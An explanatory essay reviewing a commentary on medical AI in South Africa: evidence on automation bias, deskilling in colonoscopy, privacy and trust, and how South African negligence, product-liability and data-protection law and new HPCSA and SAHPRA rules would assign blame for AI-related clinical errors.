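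Experience offers radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists received suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, and very experienced ones 45.5%. Both groups rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right. But the researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than software in clinical use has, so these figures are weak evidence of how often patients would come to harm.

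Automation bias may be more like ordinary deference to a trusted adviser than a problem specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors given the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. The bias would still be a larger problem with AI, because one faulty program can give the same bad advice in hundreds of hospitals.

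### Deskilling

Moodley also worries that doctors who rely on AI will lose skills they acquired through years of practice. This was mostly conjecture at the time. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported what they believe is the first evidence of such an effect on a measure that matters to patients.

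Four Polish centres began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. They switched it on some days and off on others, so the same doctors continued to perform some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

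This was an observational study, and the mix of patients changed at the same time as the technology. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity for people on their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of patients had been referred. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for polyps. Doctors may have hurried this step because they had more patients.

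Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients who had AI-assisted procedures in the same period, which is also below the 28.4% from before AI arrived. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the software should have made up for it. The loss of skill may have been larger than the software's benefit, but a change in the patients would explain both falls more simply. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) per colonoscopy did not change.

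Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested the question differently in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

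| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but showed no clear sign of having learned anything lasting from it.

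Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, and may have become less vigilant whenever the software was off. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, which could have given them time to recover. The Norwegian result also does not rule out a decline among experienced doctors, because its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

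A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed one centre for three years and found no decline in performance in colonoscopies done without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this robust evidence, although it acknowledges that the team included developers of the software. It also mistakenly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when the Polish study included only experienced ones. Moodley's warning remains reasonable, but the evidence for lasting loss of skill is weak. None of these studies addresses trainees who use AI from their first day and may never learn to work without it.

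### Privacy and trust

Moodley argues that removing names from health data may not keep patients anonymous, because several harmless-looking details can identify someone when combined. Suppose a hospital releases records with each patient's sex, date of birth and home town. A town of 50,000 people has about 25,000 women and girls, spread over roughly 30,000 possible birth dates, so a woman will often be the only one in town with her date of birth. Anyone with a second list that includes names and birth dates, such as a leaked customer database, could match the two and read her diagnosis.

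Machine learning can re-identify people from much less obvious details. Moodley cites a 2018 study in which Na and colleagues matched about 95% of adults in a US survey to their records using physical activity data and basic demographic information. An attacker would need separate activity data for the same people with names attached, which a fitness company might have. Moodley adds that a three-dimensional brain scan can contain enough of the face for recognition software to work. These examples show that re-identification is possible, but not how often it happens to real patients.

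Moodley sees confidentiality as the basis of a patient's trust in a doctor. This is plausible for someone with HIV or a psychiatric illness, who may say nothing if others could find out. A patient choosing a surgeon probably cares more about competence, and Moodley also warns that patients may lose trust if they believe AI has made doctors less skilled.

Bottrell (2026), in *The Use of AI in Clinical Contexts Could Harm Trust*, argues that distrust of AI software can spread to the doctor who uses it, and cites a survey of 17 countries in which 61% of people were ambivalent about trusting AI or unwilling to do so. The survey measured trust in AI generally, so it cannot show whether distrust spreads to doctors. In a more direct test, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults invented advertisements for family doctors. Participants rated the doctors as less competent, trustworthy and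 empathetic if the advertisement mentioned AI, even for administrative work. The differences were modest, and people may judge an unknown doctor in an advertisement more harshly than their own.

There is less evidence from South Africa. In a 2025 survey for the Global Center on AI Governance, Junck and Matiti found that 73% of South Africans had not heard of AI or knew little about it, and 43% were optimistic that it would improve health and wellbeing. Many patients evidently have no settled view of AI. None of these studies tests Moodley's specific claim about confidentiality. To test it, researchers would have to compare how patients' trust changes after a privacy breach and after a clinical mistake.

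### Data extraction, chatbots and energy

Moodley also warns that rich countries may extract data from poorer ones at growing speed while companies profit from the results. The scoping review suggests that South African researchers also struggle to get their own country's data, so keeping the data at home would not be enough. Moodley warns that chatbots that imitate people may cause psychological harm, especially to children. Szabo and colleagues have since pointed to well-documented suicides associated with chatbot use, and to a ban on AI therapy in the US state of Illinois. They also report that South Africa has only 1.52 psychiatrists per 100,000 people, which helps to explain why therapy chatbots are attractive there despite the danger. Moodley's environmental concern is the hardest to assess. Moodley acknowledges that online services save travel, but the commentary gives no figures for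 the energy or water that medical AI consumes, so readers cannot compare the two.

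## Who is accountable when medical AI contributes to an error?

Moodley argues that companies that develop AI should meet the same high standards as makers of drugs and medical devices. According to the commentary's abstract, the law should also deal with negligence "due to robotics" as it deals with negligence by doctors and other human providers. These comparisons lead to different rules. South African courts generally hold a doctor liable only if the doctor was at fault, but under the Consumer Protection Act of 2008, the maker of a defective product can owe compensation even if it took every reasonable care. An injured patient would therefore have to prove that somebody was careless if the law for AI followed the rules for doctors, but not if it followed the rules for drug makers.

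The comparison with doctors also has a more basic problem, because negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person would, and software is not a person. Werksmans, a South African law firm, points out that the country's law does not recognise AI systems as legal actors, so a patient cannot sue one. The negligent party has to be the clinician who used the software, the hospital that chose it, the developer that trained it or the vendor that sold it. Moodley does not explain how a law should determine which of them is responsible.

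Moodley mentions two situations that such a law would have to cover, a doctor following wrong advice from an AI tool and a doctor rejecting good advice. Ngcobo's 2025 article on the ethics and law of medical AI reports that South African courts had not yet ruled on AI in a malpractice case, so predictions of the likely outcomes have to rely on general rules.

### A doctor who follows wrong advice

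Suppose a woman comes to a hospital with chest pain. A decision-support tool rates her risk of a heart attack as low, the doctor sends her home, and she has a heart attack that night.

If she sues the doctor, the court will ask whether the doctor showed the usual skill and care of doctors in the same branch of medicine. This test comes from *Van Wyk v Lewis* (1924), in which a surgeon relied on a nurse to count the swabs and left one inside a patient. The court did not find the surgeon negligent. By analogy, a doctor may rely on software where reasonable colleagues would do the same. Much would depend on whether anyone had validated the tool for patients like her, and on whether her symptoms or heart tracing should have raised doubts. The doctor might win if nothing looked wrong, but would probably lose for ignoring an abnormal tracing because the software gave a low score.

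The woman could also sue the hospital, which is liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as buying a tool that nobody had tested. A negligence claim against the developer would be harder, because the company holds most of the evidence about how it trained and tested the software. Werksmans warns that fault-based negligence law may not work for complex AI systems when nobody can trace the harm to a human error.

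The HPCSA's rules are stricter about the doctor's role. Bowmans' *South Africa* (2025), a law firm's summary of Booklet 20, explains that the practitioner must always make the final decision and remains accountable for it. Practitioners should also use only AI validated for reliability and cultural appropriateness. Breaking these rules of professional conduct does not automatically make a doctor liable for damages, though a court may take the rules into account. A doctor who asked an unvalidated chatbot about the woman's chest pain could face a disciplinary complaint even if she recovered fully.

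The woman could also bring a product liability claim. Section 61 of the Consumer Protection Act makes producers, importers, distributors and retailers liable for harm from defective goods or inadequate warnings, without proof of negligence. It may even reach the hospital, because the Act treats a service provider who applies goods while providing a service as a supplier of those goods. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that pure software may not count as a "good" in some jurisdictions. South Africa's Act largely avoids this problem because it defines goods to include software and licences to use it. Moodley is right that the Act does not explicitly mention AI, but this matters less than the commentary implies. A vendor that offers its tool only over the internet might still argue that it provides a service.

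It would be harder to show that the tool was defective. Under the Act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. If the vendor had disclosed that the tool misses 5% of heart attacks, and that figure is accurate, the woman's may simply be one of those. She would have a better case if the tool missed far more heart attacks in women than in men and the vendor had not warned the hospital. *A New Argument* similarly treats a system as arguably defective if it repeatedly misclassifies an identifiable type of patient. Product liability may therefore work better against bias than against occasional, unpredictable errors.

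Section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) also restricts decisions that have legal or substantial effects on a person if they are based solely on automated processing that profiles the person, for example by assessing their health. It allows exceptions, including decisions under a law or code of conduct that protects the person's interests. The section would not apply if the doctor examined the woman and weighed the score against other findings. But if the doctor had approved fifty scores in a row without looking at the patients, a court might well call the decision automated. The South African Medical Association's AI task team warns in its review of Booklet 20 that superficial human involvement could breach section 71. Automation bias makes superficial involvement more likely.

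Section 99 of POPIA lets people sue the organisation responsible for processing their data for a breach without proving intent or negligence. A hospital that turned human review into a formality could therefore owe a patient compensation even if no doctor was careless. The patient would still have to show that the breach caused her harm.

The X-ray vans that screen for tuberculosis raise the same issue more directly, because the software's score usually determines who goes home without a further test. It is debatable whether one X-ray score amounts to a "profile". A code of conduct under POPIA could settle this, for example by letting people ask for a human reading.

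### A doctor who rejects right advice

Now suppose the tool had rated the woman's risk as high and the doctor overruled it. The software worked, so she has no product claim unless its design led the doctor to dismiss the warning. This is possible, because doctors who see as many false alarms as the Epic Sepsis Model produced will start to ignore warnings. Section 71 does not help her either, because a person made the decision. She is left with a negligence claim against the doctor or the hospital.

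The court would ask what a reasonable doctor would have done with the same information. The doctor was not negligent just because the tool was right or is more accurate than doctors on average. If the doctor had noted at the time that the tool seemed to have mistaken an old scar on the heart for a new problem, the decision might be defensible even though it was wrong. It would be harder to defend if the doctor gave no reason. The standard also changes with medical practice. Once most emergency doctors use such a tool and act on its high scores, ignoring a high score will be harder to justify.

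Booklet 20 entitles doctors to disagree with AI but offers them no protection if the disagreement turns out badly. Hitzeroth (2026), in *AI*, argues that health policy should say explicitly that clinicians need not defer to AI they disagree with. Hitzeroth, who advises doctors at the Medical Protection Society, also urges them not to defer just to reduce their risk of blame.

Booklet 20 relies on doctors' independent judgement, which may be too much to ask. A doctor who follows wrong advice from the software can at least blame the tool, and the patient may have a claim against its vendor, but a doctor who rejects right advice usually has nobody to share the blame with. The law therefore gives doctors some reason to agree with the software, which undermines that judgement.

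### What has changed since the commentary

South Africa has filled several of the gaps Moodley described in 2023, though there is no evidence that the commentary prompted any of the changes.

| Position in the commentary | What followed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research ethics guidance lacked content on AI; a section was in preparation | Third edition of the national guidelines (2024) | In use |
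| Developers should meet standards like those for device makers | Requirements for AI medical devices (September 2025) | In use, but product registration had not begun when they appeared |
| The HPCSA had no guidance on AI | Booklet 20 (late 2025) | In use |
| South Africa had no AI-specific law | Draft national AI policy (April 2026) | Withdrawn; redraft under way |

The research guidelines give ethics committees 11 questions to ask about an AI study, including whether the system suits South Africa, how researchers will protect vulnerable groups and what will happen to participants' data after they die. They also recommend that committees bring in data-science experts. Such reviews may catch problems early, but they do not help a hospital that buys a finished product from abroad.

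The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) regulates medicines and devices. Its *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) comes closest to Moodley's wish to treat developers like device makers. A company that imports or makes medical AI needs a licence and must sort each product into one of four risk classes. For the two highest classes, it must show that WHO or a recognised foreign regulator has approved the product. It must also address whether software trained abroad works equally well for South Africans, and report incidents such as a misdiagnosis that delayed treatment.

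These requirements have two large gaps. SAHPRA licenses companies but had not started registering individual devices, so a licensed vendor's product may not have gone through a full South African review. General-purpose chatbots also fall outside the rules unless someone adapts them for a specific medical purpose, though SAHPRA says an instruction prompt can be enough to do this. The early adopters Moodley describes, who used ChatGPT for sick certificates and patient letters, were probably not using a medical device.

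Software can also become less accurate after approval, such as when a hospital starts treating a different mix of patients. SAHPRA expects manufacturers to monitor for this and to notify the regulator before making significant changes. *Legal and ethical principles governing the use of artificial intelligence in radiology* suggests borrowing a rule from radiation safety and keeping the risk as low as reasonably achievable throughout the software's life. This rule would help a court decide whether a developer or hospital had done enough, though the parties could still dispute what was reasonable.

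Sources give different dates for Booklet 20. Bowmans dates the announcement to 20 November 2025, while the council's own notice, HPCSA's *Updated Ethical Guidelines* (2025), was last updated on 4 December. Hitzeroth's March article wrongly dates publication to 2026. In its notice, the council calls the booklet "revised", presumably because it had circulated an earlier draft.

Section 4.1 of the booklet is difficult to comply with. According to the task team, it tells practitioners to use only technology that is not secret, but SAHPRA observes that developers of the best-known commercial language models usually treat their training data and design as trade secrets. Read literally, the rule would exclude many tools that doctors already use, which is surely not what the HPCSA intended.

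Moodley also cites two international texts that address accountability. WHO's 2021 guidance sets out six principles covering autonomy, safety, transparency, accountability, equity and sustainability, under which people must remain in control of medical decisions. The EU AI Act, now law, imposes duties on the makers of high-risk systems, but other laws determine who must compensate an injured patient.

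South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the news outlet News24 then discovered that several of the academic sources cited in the draft were fictitious. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed the problem and withdrew the draft that month, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). A formal notice followed on 12 June. The fictitious sources were apparently AI hallucinations, the kind of error Moodley feared in medical evidence.

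Any binding AI law in South Africa is some way off. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that Malatsi promised in September to produce a new draft of the AI policy by March. The draft will go to cabinet by March 2027 and open for public comment only afterwards, van Rooyen (2026) explains in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that by late November officials were telling a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft, and that committee members were considering a dedicated AI Act.

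### Does South Africa need new liability rules?

The task team welcomes Booklet 20 but says it leaves "meaningful human oversight" undefined. The team wants the booklet to require that practitioners can understand and question an AI output, and that they document when it influences a decision. These records would help in both chest-pain cases, since a court could see what the doctor had considered. The team also proposes three levels of risk, each with its own safeguards, but the levels overlap. It classes decision-support tools that a clinician reviews as moderate risk and systems that inform diagnosis as high risk, and many tools fit both descriptions.

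The team's other main worry is that doctors may bear the cost of harms caused by foreign vendors. Full professional accountability does not make a doctor legally liable for every software fault, because a court would still ask whether the doctor was negligent. But patients are likely to sue whichever person or hospital they can find. Hitzeroth (2026), in *AI scribing in healthcare*, explains that Medical Protection helps its members with claims about their own judgement, but would not normally indemnify them for a software failure. Hitzeroth also advises caution about contracts in which a doctor agrees to cover the AI supplier's losses. In the state sector, the hospital or health department may be responsible for the claim.

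The task team wants Booklet 20 to require AI vendors to settle disputes in South Africa. The HPCSA has no power over vendors, but it could tell practitioners to avoid those that refuse. The problem is smaller for licensed devices, because the Consumer Protection Act lets a patient sue the local importer without having to pursue a developer overseas. But if a doctor subscribes to a foreign chatbot online, there may be no importer.

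Academic lawyers have disagreed about how much of the existing system is adequate. In 2022, Naidoo, Bottomley, Naidoo, Donnelly and Thaldar called South Africa's policy frameworks inadequate for medical AI and named outdated legislation and liability among five problems that a national policy should address. In *First Do No Harm*, published the same year, Donnelly found that health policy encouraged the use of AI without giving substantive principles to guide it, and made a case for strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. In *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare* (2023), Bottomley and Thaldar were more sceptical of the standard remedies. They worried that making physicians answer for AI would discourage them from using it, and that product liability law fits poorly with software that keeps learning after its sale.

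Ngcobo has more confidence in the existing institutions, arguing in the 2025 article that the HPCSA and SAHPRA can apply international principles without a new agency, and that the Constitution's right of access to health care may eventually oblige the state to provide AI that clearly helps patients. Part of this argument depends on extending SAHPRA's pre-market approval of devices to AI, which is optimistic because SAHPRA has not begun registering products. On liability, Ngcobo is much closer to the 2022 proposals and urgently calls for statutory guidance. Ngcobo mentions strict liability for developers and a hybrid model that would divide responsibility among developers, institutions and clinicians.

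Existing law can probably handle a careless doctor, a reckless hospital or a tool with a hidden bias, even if the patient has trouble proving the case. It helps a patient least when a careful doctor reasonably relies on a sound tool that happens to be wrong. Strict liability for defective products would not help that patient, because the product has no defect. *A New Argument* favours no-fault compensation, in which a fund pays injured patients regardless of who was to blame. If the fund covered only AI errors, however, a patient harmed by software would receive money while one with the same injury from a doctor's honest mistake would not. A fund for all medical injuries would avoid this unfairness but cost far more, and South Africa's provincial health departments already struggle to pay malpractice claims.
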